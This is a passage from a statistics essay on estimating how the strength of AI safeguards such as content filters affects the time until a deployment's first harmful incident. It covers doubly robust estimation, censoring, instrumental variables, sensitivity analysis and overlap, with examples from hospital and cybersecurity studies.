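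They also tested the method on artificial data with a yes-or-no outcome and four background characteristics. For 1,000 observations, the table gives the average bias over the dose range in percentage points, with the typical (root-mean-square) error in brackets.

| Method | Both models wrong | Only dose model right | Only outcome model right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-computation | 2.6 (3.1) | 2.6 (3.1) | 0.1 (1.5) | 0.1 (1.5) |
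| Weighting | 2.4 (4.0) | 0.9 (2.9) | 2.4 (4.0) | 0.9 (2.9) |
| Doubly robust | 2.0 (3.1) | 0.8 (2.4) | 0.7 (2.5) | 0.7 (2.3) |

The doubly robust estimator had little bias as long as at least one of its two models was correct. But it was noisier than g-computation with a correct outcome model, and in small samples the noise can matter more than the bias. With 100 observations, g-computation with the wrong outcome model had a typical error of 5.5 points, compared with 6.5 for the doubly robust estimator with both models correct. An operator with a hundred deployments may therefore be better off with a simple outcome model.

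*Doubly Robust Estimation of Marginal Cumulative Incidence Curves for Competing Risk Analysis* found the same extra noise in a method for data with competing events, such as a bot's retirement. The paper recommends outcome regression to researchers who trust their outcome model.

Kennedy and colleagues estimated such a curve for 2,976 American hospitals. The dose was nursing hours per patient day, and the outcome was whether Medicare penalised the hospital for having too many patients return. The estimated chance of a penalty was flat at about 73% up to five hours, then fell to about 60% at eleven. An earlier study of the same hospitals compared only higher staffing with lower, so it could not show that extra nursing hours seem to make little difference below five. A filter could similarly have a range of low intensities where tightening it has little effect.

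Double robustness protects only against a wrong model. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches for estimating average treatment effects*, list the absence of unmeasured confounding as a separate assumption. The method also can't correct for a badly defined dose. *A Doubly Robust Approach to Evaluating the Impact of Hospital Length of Stay* found that fracture patients who stayed more than 20 days recovered much worse, but it warns that the length of a stay partly reflects how the patient is doing. Red-teaming hours have the same problem when they increase because testers keep finding vulnerabilities.

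### Machine-learning fits and sample splitting

An analyst can use machine learning for both models, since they only have to predict well, but such models can overfit. If the outcome model is so flexible that it reproduces every outcome in the log, every Y − Ŝ is zero. The correction then disappears, and the pseudo-outcomes repeat the g-computation curve with all its errors.

*Cross-fitting* prevents this. The analyst divides the deployments into, say, five groups, fits both models on four of them and computes pseudo-outcomes for the fifth, so that no deployment's outcome helps to predict itself. After repeating this for each group, the analyst smooths all the pseudo-outcomes together. Kennedy and colleagues instead limit the complexity of the models in their original proofs, though they mention sample splitting as a way to relax the limit.

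A cross-fitted model can still be wrong. Doss (2025), in *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve*, points out that machine-learning methods still rely on some structure in the data, such as only a few features mattering. Without that structure, their estimates can improve so slowly as data grows that the models are in effect misspecified. Cross-fitting also leaves less data for each fit. With five folds and a log of 40 incidents, each fit uses only about 32 of them.

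### Deployments whose outcome is unknown

When the log ends before 12 months, Y is unknown for some deployments. The simplest remedy is to use the second weight introduced earlier, one over the probability of still being under observation. This method relies entirely on the censoring model, and it discards every deployment whose observation ended early without an incident.

*Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (Schuessler, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2026) uses a *censoring-robust transformation* instead. The paper is about comparing patients just above and just below a treatment threshold, but the transformed outcome can replace Y in other methods too.

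Suppose 90% of similar deployments get through the first six months without an incident and 80% of those get through the next six, so true 12-month survival is 72%. After six months, observation ends for a random half of the deployments still free of incidents. The table shows the transformed outcomes when the survival model correctly predicts 80% for the second half of the year and when it wrongly predicts 60%.

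| What the log shows | Model predicts 80% | Model predicts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Incident in months 1–6 | 0 | 0 |
| No incident by month 6, then observation ends | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Incident in months 7–12 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| No incident in 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Average over all deployments | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A deployment that leaves observation at month six gets the survival model's prediction for the remaining months. One that stays gets the same prediction plus twice the difference between its actual result and the prediction, because it also represents one that left. These differences correct the model's error, so the estimated average matches the true one. If the survival model is right, a wrong estimate of the chance of leaving doesn't bias the average either.

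In simulations with 5,000 observations, Schuessler and colleagues found that weighting by a single censoring curve worked when everyone had the same pattern of censoring but left clear bias when the pattern was more complicated. Their transformation, used with machine-learning models of survival and censoring, removed most of that bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% to 97% of the time.

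To estimate the dose-response curve, the analyst replaces Y in the pseudo-outcome with the transformed outcome. This slightly changes the conditions for double robustness. The error formula of Jin and colleagues implies that the estimate is consistent if the survival model is right, or if the models of intensity *and* censoring are both right. An operator who knows exactly how the team sets filters, but doesn't know why some bots go offline early, therefore still needs the survival model to be right.

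### How far to trust the estimated curve

At the window width that gives the smallest overall error, smoothing bias can be as large as the random error, so the usual confidence interval is centred in the wrong place. Kennedy and colleagues accept this bias and describe their intervals as covering a smoothed version of the curve. Another option is to use a narrower window, which reduces the bias but widens the interval.

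Wu and Cui estimate how sharply the curve bends and subtract the resulting bias. In one of their simulations, with a curved dose-response function and 8,000 observations, the corrected intervals contained the true value 94.3% of the time and had an average length of 0.233. Intervals from a narrower window contained it 94.7% of the time but were about a quarter longer, at 0.295. Wu and Cui studied censored doses, but their correction builds on earlier work with fully recorded doses.

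A 95% interval at one intensity applies only to that intensity. An operator who scans the curve for the best setting compares many intensities at once and needs a simultaneous band, which is wider because it must cover the whole curve. Wu and Cui's bands with the standard window contained the entire true curve in 94.1% to 96.0% of simulated datasets.

### Testing whether intensity matters at all

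An operator may want to know whether the curve is flat before estimating its shape. Jin and colleagues test whether survival to a chosen time t is the same at every dose, and their test avoids the slow convergence of the curve estimate.

They take a function c(a) of the dose and compute the *contrast*

E[(S(t; A) − average height of the curve) × c(A)].

For instance, c might be −1 below intensity 1.0 and +1 above it. In the running example, the causal 12-month survival averages 24 percentage points higher above 1.0 than below it, and the contrast is half of that, 0.12. The curve is flat if and only if the contrast is zero for every choice of c.

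An estimate of survival at a dose of exactly 1.5 can use only deployments near that dose, but a contrast averages over all of them. The contrast's error therefore shrinks at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, after a correction that uses the models of dose, survival and censoring. The test computes contrasts for a family of functions and takes the largest in absolute value. It gets a p-value by comparing that maximum with values simulated as if the curve were flat.

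A family of functions that jump once from −1 to +1 suits a curve that only rises or only falls. If the curve changes direction, the family needs functions that can change direction too. But trying every possible function would produce apparent patterns even from pure noise.

Jin and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial datasets in each of several settings, with between 100 and 1,000 observations per dataset. When the dose had no effect, the tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended, once the samples were large enough. The exception was a family of functions with 50 pieces and no limit on how much they could vary, which gave far too many false alarms in small samples. For a steadily rising curve, the tests had good power with a structured family or a small number of pieces. For a curve that changed direction, limiting the functions' total variation worked best. Jin and colleagues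 don't know which family is best in general, so an operator should pick one before looking at the incidents.

They then applied the test to 165 people who had received the HIV antibody, 85 of whom later acquired HIV. The dose was the antibody's concentration in the blood on day 61, and the outcome was remaining free of an HIV diagnosis for the next 500 days. After they adjusted for body weight and region, the estimated curve was nearly flat, and none of the p-values was significant.

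This is weak evidence that the antibody level doesn't matter, because the sample was small and concentrations rose and fell with each of ten infusions. Another analysis of the trials found that the risk of infection at a given moment did depend on the concentration at that moment. An operator who records a filter's threshold only at launch could miss a real effect in the same way. The test also uses survival at only one time. If a filter delayed most incidents from month two to month ten, survival at month 12 would be almost unchanged, and the test at month 12 would probably miss the delay.

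### Assuming that more filtering never hurts

An analyst can avoid choosing a window by assuming that the curve never falls as intensity rises. *Isotonic regression* then fits the closest non-decreasing curve to the pseudo-outcomes. Suppose their averages at four equally common intensities are 55%, 66%, 62% and 77%. The drop from 66% to 62% violates the assumption, so the method replaces both values with their average and returns 55%, 64%, 64% and 77%.

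Doss builds confidence intervals on this idea. To check whether survival at intensity 1.5 could be 70%, one fits the best non-decreasing curve twice, once freely and once with the requirement that it equal 70% at 1.5. If the requirement makes the fit much worse, one rules out 70%. The interval contains every value not ruled out this way. Unlike some earlier intervals for monotone curves, it doesn't require an estimate of the curve's slope, which is hard to get. The method is also doubly robust, though Doss developed it for outcomes without censoring.

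Assuming monotonicity helps most when the safeguard has no effect, because the true curve is then flat and the error of isotonic regression shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2). Where the curve rises steadily, the error shrinks only as fast as n^(−1/3). This is slower than with smoothing, because isotonic regression doesn't assume that the curve is smooth.

The assumption can also hide a problem. Doss notes that a non-monotone estimate may be a sign that the analyst has missed some confounders. In the running example, observed survival was 77%, 79%, 66%, 63% and 73%, and the fall in the middle is a warning that something is wrong. Isotonic regression, with the five points weighted equally, would remove that warning by changing the figures to 71% at the first four intensities and 73% at the last. The analyst would then conclude that the filter has almost no effect, so it is safer to look at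 the unrestricted curve first.

For some safeguards, the assumption is false. Suppose a company's chatbot has a monthly hazard of 0.05 without a filter and 0.02 with a moderate one. A strict filter would lower it to 0.01 if everyone kept using the chatbot, but 40% of staff find it so annoying that they switch to an unfiltered tool, which would have a hazard of 0.05 if everyone used it. If each tool contributes in proportion to its use, the total hazard is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.026. The chance of a year without an incident rises from 55% with no filter to 79% with the moderate one, then falls to 73% with the strict one.

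If the log covers only the company's own chatbot, the recorded hazard under the strict filter is 0.006 and survival is 93%. The recorded curve is then monotone, but it omits the harm that has moved to other chatbots. Whether monotonicity is reasonable therefore depends on which incidents the operator includes. It is probably reasonable for a filter on an agent that has no substitute, but I would not assume it for a chatbot whose users can easily switch to another.

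### Neural networks for the whole problem

In *Continuous Treatment Recommendation with Deep Survival Dose Response Function (DeepSDRF)*, Zhu and Gallego (2021) use neural networks to model both the dose and the survival times. They train one set of recurrent networks, which read data in time order, to estimate the generalised propensity score, and a second set to predict survival from the dose and the score. They test this on simulated data and on intensive-care records, where one of the doses was medication to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis.

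The networks can use a long history of measurements, such as a deployment's daily traffic, and they estimate curves for particular kinds of patient as well as an average curve. An operator might use such a model to choose a different filter setting for each type of bot.

However, the final step has no correction like the one in Kennedy and colleagues' pseudo-outcome, so errors in the estimated score carry over into the curve. Zhu and Gallego train 25 networks of each kind from different random starting points, average all 625 combinations, and use the spread among them to measure uncertainty. But they train every network on the same data, so the spread doesn't show how much the curve would change with a different sample of patients. With 40 incidents in a log, all 625 curves could be close together and still be far from the truth.

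## Confounding by deployment context

All the estimators so far, including the doubly robust ones, assume that the log records every factor that influences both the choice of intensity and the risk. Deployment logs rarely do, which is the main objection to using these estimators on them.

*Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) describes a well-known medical example of this problem. Observational studies raised fears that nifedipine, a drug for high blood pressure, caused heart attacks, but randomised trials about a decade later showed that it was safe. High blood pressure is itself a risk factor for heart attacks, so the people taking the drug were already at higher risk.

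### The objection, premise by premise

Applied to AI safeguards, the argument has three premises.

1. Operators choose stronger safeguards where they expect more harm.
2. Their expectations rest partly on information that is not in the log.
3. That information does help to predict incidents.

If all three are true, then among deployments with the same recorded context, those with stronger safeguards are more dangerous on average. Adjusting for the recorded context doesn't remove this difference, so an effective safeguard looks weak or even harmful.

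Operators strengthen safeguards where they expect more harm, since that is the point of a risk review. But safeguard strength also depends on other things, such as how careful the operator is. A careful operator may run strict filters and also vet its customers, fix bugs quickly and train its staff. Stronger safeguards then go with *lower* hidden risk, and the bias makes the filters look more effective than they are. A log that covers many operators probably contains both patterns, and the analyst may not know which one dominates.

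The premise about missing information is also plausible, since a reviewer may have heard something worrying on a sales call, or tried the bot for ten minutes and disliked its answers. Operators can record more of what reviewers learn, but a rough record helps less than one might expect. Suppose the log in the running example flags high-risk deployments, but the flag is sometimes wrong. The table shows what an analyst with unlimited data would estimate after adjusting for the flag.

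| Share of deployments flagged correctly | Estimated 12-month survival at a = 0.5 | Estimated 12-month survival at a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No flag in the log | 79% | 63% |
| 80% | 74% | 65% |
| 95% | 64% | 72% |
| 100% | 55% | 77% |

If the flag is right 80% of the time, the estimate still has the wrong sign. If it is right 95% of the time, the analyst finds a gain of 8 percentage points, when the true gain is 22. The operator's staff know the true risk in this example, so their choices are correlated with the flag's mistakes. About 65% of the deployments that were flagged as low-risk but ran at 1.5 are actually high-risk.

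The objection assumes that hidden information predicts incidents, which may be false if staff judge risk poorly. Hunches unrelated to danger change the intensity more or less at random, which helps the analyst. The objection therefore applies most strongly to operators whose staff judge risk well.

### When adjustment can work

Adjustment can work if staff have no discretion over the setting. Suppose a company's written rule starts every filter at intensity 0.5, adds 0.6 if the bot can move money, and adds 0.4 if it is open to the public. If the log records both features and staff always follow the rule, information missing from the log, such as what someone heard on a sales call, cannot have influenced the setting.

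However, such a rule gives every deployment with the same features the same intensity, so the analyst cannot compare similar deployments at different intensities. The analyst needs intensity to vary among these deployments for reasons unrelated to risk. That variation might come from a revision of the rule that reached some teams a few months before others for administrative reasons, or from thresholds and randomised settings that the operator deliberately builds in.

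Staff will also sometimes override the rule, probably for good reasons. It is better to log the setting the rule proposed and compare deployments by that, much as clinical trials compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. The overridden deployments should stay in the analysis because staff picked them out for their risk.

To give adjustment its best chance, an operator should log:

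- the proposed setting, the chosen setting and the reason for any difference
- everything the person choosing could see, including risk scores, customer questionnaires, test results and free-text notes
- how much there is to attack, such as the tools and data the system can reach and the traffic expected at launch
- how hard people are likely to try, for which earlier attacks on the same customer are a useful sign
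- which other safeguards were running, and at what settings
- the date of every entry, so that the analyst can tell what staff knew when they chose the intensity

Some variables in the log should be left out of the adjustment. Adjusting for a variable that the safeguard changes, such as later traffic, can remove part of the safeguard's effect, as noted earlier. It can also produce an apparent effect where none exists, even if the operator assigned intensities at random.

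Suppose half of all deployments have determined attackers. In a year, 40% of these deployments have an incident, compared with 4% of the others. These rates are the same under a strict filter and a loose one, so 22% of all deployments have an incident with either filter. The loose filter raises many alerts only in deployments with attackers, while the strict one raises many alerts everywhere. An analyst who compares only deployments with many alerts will find incidents in 40% of those with the loose filter and 22% of those with the strict one, so the strict filter will seem to cut incidents nearly in half even though it has no effect. Comparing only deployments with the same risk rating can create the same bias if staff update the rating after launch.

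### Threat and exposure in cybersecurity

Researchers who study companies' defences against hackers have long faced this problem. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Woods and Böhme show how simple statistics produce spurious results in which firms that spend more on security, or apply more updates, are compromised more often. They argue that a study must also model threat and exposure, which for an AI deployment would mean how hard people try to misuse it and how much there is to misuse. In studies that account for both, they find that the level of security is important in explaining which firms are compromised.

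Exposure can account for most of the differences between organisations. *Rotten apples or bad harvest?* examined abuse, such as phishing sites, at 45,358 web-hosting providers. Structural factors such as size and type of business explained 84% of the variation in abuse counts. For 105 providers closely matched on these factors, a few other factors, including prices and the popularity of the hosted websites, explained 77% of the remaining variation. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews another hosting study, in which the number of addresses and domains explained 71% of the variance in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

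These percentages show that differences in exposure can easily hide the effect of a safeguard if an analyst omits exposure or measures it badly. For AI deployments, the obvious counterpart to exposure is traffic. The percentages don't prove that security matters little, because if every provider had equally good security, it would explain none of the variance, however much abuse it prevented.

Threat is harder to measure. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* notes that financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls, because attackers target them more. An AI operator might know that a customer is in finance, but not that a criminal group has taken an interest in that customer this month.

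### Two studies of hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and identified 938 data breaches. They measured the intensity of security by counting the technologies each hospital used from a list including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. Hospitals with more technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach.

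They explain this by dividing hospitals into "substantive" adopters, which integrate security into their daily work, and "symbolic" ones, which mostly adopt it for show. The association between security technologies and breaches got worse over time in the symbolic group and showed no clear trend in the substantive group. But they inferred the two groups from the hospitals' breach histories with a statistical model, without observing how seriously each hospital took its security, so it is not surprising that one group's history looks worse.

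Confounding is a simpler explanation. Angst and colleagues used hospital characteristics, such as size, to help predict which group a hospital belonged to, but did not adjust for them when estimating the effect of the technologies. Large hospitals may buy more security and also have more records to lose. Angst and colleagues also counted a breach anywhere in a hospital chain as a breach at every hospital in it. If big chains buy more security technology, this way of counting alone would link technology to breaches.

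Angst and colleagues checked whether hospitals were buying security in response to breaches by relating each year's technologies to breaches in later years, and each year's breaches to technologies in later years. The results hardly changed. This makes reverse causation less likely as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a lasting difference in risk between hospitals. They also suggest that well-publicised security may attract hackers who want to boast of beating it. In that case some of the harm would be a real effect of the safeguard, and the data can't separate it from confounding.

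*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) reached a more encouraging result with a Cox model of the time to a breach that included hospital size and academic status. It separates investments that hospitals made before any breach from those they made in response to one. The sample was 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013). In a version of the model that measures investment in money, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower hazard (hazard ratio 0.960, 95% interval roughly 0.93 to 0.99). Reactive investment had no detectable effect (hazard ratio 0.998).

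The 4% reduction applies to hospitals not subject to a law that the model also includes. For hospitals subject to it, the coefficients imply a reduction of only about 1%. These results don't show that reactive spending is useless, because a hospital that spends reactively has already had a breach, so it was probably a weaker or more tempting target than one that never had to react. Kwon and Johnson correct for hospitals choosing when to invest, but such corrections require their own assumptions about how hospitals choose.

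The two studies found effects with opposite signs in the same industry and over overlapping years. Part of the difference may come from how they count breaches. For 2005 to 2010, Angst and colleagues found 515 hospitals with at least one breach, while Kwon and Johnson found 234.

### An association from an insurance broker

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports the closest thing to a dose-response result in this field. The company compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. The dose was the share of workstations and laptops running software that detects attacks on individual machines. Each 25-percentage-point increase in coverage was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. If the drops compound, the likelihood would be about a third lower with full coverage than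 with none.

The announcement calls this a correlation and mentions no adjustment for threat or exposure. The company also sells cyber insurance and advice, so it has an interest in the answer. It also found that firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, although rehearsals mainly prepare a firm for what happens *after* a breach. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better security habits. It seems at least as likely that well-run firms both rehearse and have better security, in which case good management may also explain part of the drop associated with wider coverage. Unlike the bias in the running example, this one would make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

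### Instrumental variables

If the log can't capture the reasons for a setting, an analyst can look for variation in settings that doesn't depend on those reasons. An *instrumental variable*, or instrument, is a variable that shifts the dose, is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the dose.

Suppose two reviewers set the filters in the running example and take new deployments in strict rotation. The lenient reviewer gives low-risk deployments an intensity of 0.3 and high-risk ones 1.3. The strict reviewer gives them 0.7 and 1.7. Both respond to risk that the log doesn't record, so comparing intensities directly would still mislead. But each reviewer gets the same mix of deployments. Of the lenient reviewer's deployments, 67.9% go a year without an incident, against 76.6% of the strict reviewer's. Dividing the difference in survival by the difference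 in average intensity gives

(76.6 − 67.9) / 0.4 ≈ 22 points per unit of intensity,

which matches the causal gain of 22 points between 0.5 and 1.5. The analyst never needed to know which deployments were high-risk. The method does give only a single slope, because two reviewers can't trace out a curve. It also fails if the strict reviewer makes other demands, such as removing a dangerous tool, because the reviewer then affects incidents by a route other than the filter.

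Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, applied an instrumental variable to data from an official survey of Israeli firms. Firms had to answer, and 81% of the 2,500 contacted did. The analysis covers the 993 that knew of a government directive on cyber defence issued in 2017. These firms had, on average, 15 of the 20 precautions the survey listed, and 46% had handled a cyber attack in the previous 12 months.

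In an ordinary regression, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher probability of an incident, even after adjusting for revenue, staff numbers, industry and internet use. Firms that attract attackers take more precautions. High-revenue firms, for example, took about 1.7 more precautions than otherwise similar firms and also had more incidents. Timing is also a problem, because some firms had probably added precautions after an attack.

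The instrument was whether a firm reported fully implementing the directive, as 39% did. With this instrument, the sign of the estimated effect reversed, and each additional precaution lowered the probability of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For large, high-revenue firms that used cloud services and sold online, moving from 13 precautions to 18 cut the estimated probability from 81% to 58%. Adopting all six basic precautions, such as strong passwords and up-to-date software, cut it from 80% to 42%.

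The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of 10.2 points per precaution to a rise of 0.8, so the interval for five precautions runs from a 51-point fall to a 4-point rise. Gandal and colleagues call the result statistically significant, citing a p-value of 0.09 and a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

A more serious doubt concerns the instrument. Firms that implemented the directive had 1.24 more precautions than similar firms that didn't, a difference far too large to be chance, so the instrument does shift the dose. But nobody assigned firms to implement the directive. Gandal and colleagues interpret implementation as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance is as good as random because the two groups of firms have similar recorded features. They also argue that vigilance affects incidents only through precautions.

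That last claim is hard to accept. The directive runs to more than 140 pages, and the survey recorded each precaution only as a yes or no. A vigilant firm may configure the same precautions better, or employ people who notice a suspicious email. Implementing firms had 1.24 more precautions, and the estimated effect was 4.7 points for each, so the finding rests on a difference of only about 6 points in the probability of an incident. If vigilance lowered the probability by 6 points in other ways, the extra precautions could have had no effect.

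One comparison in the survey seems to support this worry. Among firms with all six basic precautions, 47% of those that had implemented the directive reported an incident, against 65% of those that hadn't. If the directive worked only through precautions, these figures might be similar, so it may also have reduced incidents in other ways. Gandal and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign of timing, because firms that had the precautions without following the directive may have adopted them after an attack. The survey data fit both explanations and can't show which is right.

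They accept that the instrument is imperfect, since some firms may have implemented the directive because of an attack, and argue that this would make their estimate too small. They are right about that flaw, but if vigilance itself protects firms, that would make the estimate too large.

The outcome also adds uncertainty because firms reported attacks they had to "handle", which include failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported harm. Vigilant firms may also notice more attacks, which would hide some of the benefit.

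The size of the effect also depends on which precautions and firms the analysis covers. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same survey, looked at four basic precautions, including backups, and estimated a fall from 69% to 21% for large firms without a significant internet presence. In both versions, the ordinary regression gives the wrong sign, and I find that more convincing than any particular figure for the benefit.

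Reviewer rotation could give an AI operator a better instrument for safeguard intensity than a firm's vigilance. The analyst can confirm rotation from the log, whereas vigilance probably affects everything the firm does. The analyst should record which reviewer handled each deployment but not adjust for it, because adjusting would remove the useful variation in intensity and leave the part that depends on hidden risk.

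### How strong would hidden confounding have to be?

Without a credible instrument, an analyst can still use *sensitivity analysis* to estimate how much hidden confounding would change the conclusion. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen trace the first formal sensitivity analysis to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues about smoking. Some scientists had suggested that an unknown trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues showed that the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association, which seemed implausible.

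The running example allows a similar calculation. Suppose the log omits the risk group, and let k be the number of times higher the hazard is in the high-risk group. At the start of follow-up, the apparent hazard ratio between intensities 1.5 and 0.5 is

0.37 × (0.12 + 0.88k) / (0.88 + 0.12k),

because high-risk deployments make up 88% of those at 1.5 and 12% of those at 0.5. If k is 1, there is no confounding and the safeguard shows its true 63% reduction. If k is 2, the apparent reduction is only 38%. At about 4.1 it vanishes, and at the example's actual value of 10 the stronger safeguard appears to *raise* the hazard by 58%.

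To mask the whole 63% reduction, a hidden feature must also be at least 2.7 times as common at the higher intensity as at the lower one, however dangerous it is. In the example, high-risk deployments easily meet this condition because they are 7.4 times as common at intensity 1.5.

With a continuous dose, the analyst has to limit the hidden feature's influence at every pair of intensities. Zhang (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*, uses a limit that loosens as intensities get further apart. Write u for the hidden feature and f for the density of intensity. The model assumes that

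exp(−γ|a − a′|) ≤ [f(a′ | x, u) / f(a | x, u)] / [f(a′ | x) / f(a | x)] ≤ exp(γ|a − a′|).

The middle expression is the factor by which knowing u changes the relative chances of intensities a′ and a for a deployment with recorded context x. If γ is zero, knowing u does not change these chances and there is no hidden confounding. If γ is 0.5, knowing u can change them by a factor of at most exp(0.5), or about 1.6, for intensities one unit apart.

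Other models set a single limit Γ on the ratio f(a | x, u) / f(a | x) at every intensity. This can fit poorly when intensity is normally distributed, as in the running example, because the ratio for high-risk deployments approaches zero at low intensities, so no finite Γ holds across the whole scale. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen therefore let the limit depend on the two intensities being compared, so an analyst can allow for strong confounding between intensities that are far apart without assuming it everywhere.

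One of their models compares two deployments with the same recorded context but different hidden features. Its bounds are simple for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a deployment lasts a year. Suppose we want to know what share of the deployments that ran at intensity 0.5 would have lasted a year at 1.5. From the log, we know only that 63% of the deployments that did run at 1.5 lasted a year, or odds of 1.7 to 1. Under the model, the two groups' odds of lasting a year at 1.5 can differ by a factor of at most Γ. If Γ is 2, between 46% and 77% of the deployments that ran at 0.5 would have lasted a year at 1.5. Doing the same for deployments at every other intensity and averaging the results gives bounds on the whole dose-response curve.

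The true answer in the running example is 90%, which falls outside those bounds because a Γ of 2 is far too small. The risk groups in the example require a Γ of about 55 for this pair of intensities, and the bounds then run from 3% to 99%. When confounding is this strong, sensitivity analysis can only show that the log isn't enough to determine the answer.

The bounds are more useful for estimating the *average derivative effect*, which Zhang studies. This is the average change in the outcome, per unit of intensity, if every deployment's intensity rose by a tiny amount. Estimating it requires less overlap than estimating the full curve, but it can be near zero if the safeguard helps at some intensities and does harm at others. For a yes-or-no outcome, Zhang's constraints imply that hidden confounding can shift the estimate by at most γ times the probability of an incident, as long as fewer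 than half of deployments have incidents.

Suppose 2% of deployments have an incident within a year, and after adjustment the log shows no relation between intensity and incidents. If γ is at most 0.5, the true effect is no larger than one percentage point per unit of intensity, in either direction. An effect as strong as the one in the running example would be about two points per unit, so the analyst could rule it out in this case, but not if γ might be 1 or more.

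So the conclusion depends on which values of γ are plausible, and these can't be estimated from the data. A common way to judge them is to leave out each recorded feature in turn and measure how much the estimated propensity score changes. If dropping the most important feature, such as access to payments, corresponds to a γ of 0.3, then a γ of 1 would require an unrecorded feature with over three times as much influence on the setting. That may be unlikely where staff choose the setting by a written rule, but quite possible where they base it on conversations with customers.

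Both methods assume the outcome is known for every unit, so an analyst with a deployment log would first have to deal with censoring. The bounds also don't account for random error, so the final intervals have to be wider.

### Outcomes that the safeguard cannot affect

An analyst can also check for hidden confounding with a *negative control outcome*, an event that the safeguard can't affect but that has the same hidden causes as the incidents of interest. If stronger safeguards are still associated with more or fewer of these events after adjustment, the adjustment has missed some confounding.

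*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of ransomware victims in which 69% of the organisations that required a second proof of identity at login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. A login check has no obvious effect on whether a firm can restore its files after an attack. The review suggests that firms with the check had more mature security overall, which also helped them recover. The same maturity could make the check seem more effective at preventing attacks than it is.

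For a chatbot filter, attempts to break into the customer's ordinary website could serve as a negative control. Criminals who target a company may attack both its website and its chatbot, but the chatbot's filter does not protect the website's login page. Billing errors would be a poor choice because they have little to do with attackers, so they would look normal even if confounding were severe.

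Suppose website attacks in the running example are ten times as frequent for high-risk deployments as for low-risk ones, whatever the filter setting. An analyst who can't see the risk groups will find 4.3 times as many website attacks at intensity 1.5 as at 0.5. Since the filter can't cause website attacks, this difference must come from confounding. The apparent hazard ratio for chatbot incidents at the start of follow-up is 1.58, and dividing it by 4.3 gives the true ratio, 0.37.

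The division works only because the hidden risk multiplies both kinds of event by ten. If it only doubled website attacks, the analyst would find 1.7 times as many at the higher intensity, and the corrected hazard ratio would be 0.94, so a safeguard that removes 63% of the hazard would seem to remove 6%. A negative control is therefore safer for detecting confounding than for correcting it, and it can fail even at detection. If website attacks are rare, or their causes differ from those of chatbot incidents, finding no association between the attacks and the filter's intensity is only weak evidence against hidden confounding.

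## Overlap and the number of incidents needed

A log that records everything staff knew when they set each filter solves the problem of hidden confounding, but an operator may still be unable to estimate from it what a stronger filter does. If every payments bot ran with a strict filter, the operator has no payments bots with a loose filter to compare them with.

Overlap is the condition that rules out such gaps. It requires

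r(a, x) > 0

for every intensity a under comparison and every context x that occurs among the deployments, where r is the generalised propensity score. Because weighting divides by r, a tiny value causes nearly as much trouble as zero. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments*, therefore use a stricter version, in which r never falls below some fixed positive number. *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments* (2026) uses the term "near-violation" for cases that meet the basic condition but not the stricter one.

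### Gaps by policy and gaps by chance

A company's policy may forbid weak filters on high-risk deployments. Koo, Stuart and colleagues call this a structural violation in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026). A practical violation occurs when the company allows weak filters on such deployments but the log contains hardly any examples. More data can fix only a practical violation. In the running example, a log of 100 deployments would contain about two high-risk ones with intensities between 0.3 and 0.7, and a log of 2,000 would contain about 47. If policy required an intensity of at least 1.0 for every high-risk deployment, even a log of a million would contain none.

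Under that policy, survival at intensity 0.5 is largely unknown. At 0.5, 86% of low-risk deployments go the year without an incident, but the share of high-risk ones that do could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average over both groups is therefore between 43% and 93%. If we assume that a stronger filter never makes incidents happen sooner, the upper limit falls to 64%, because high-risk survival at 0.5 can't exceed the 41% observed at 1.0. The true average is 55%. G-computation would still return a single figure by extrapolating from high-risk deployments with stronger filters, but that figure would depend on the shape of the outcome model.

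A structural gap may not matter for the decision. If the company will never loosen the filter on a payments agent, nobody needs to know how long the agent would run before a harmful incident with a loose one. The analyst can limit the comparison of high-risk deployments to intensities of 1.0 and above. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also mentions a "philosophic difficulty" in thinking about outcomes under a treatment that someone could never receive.

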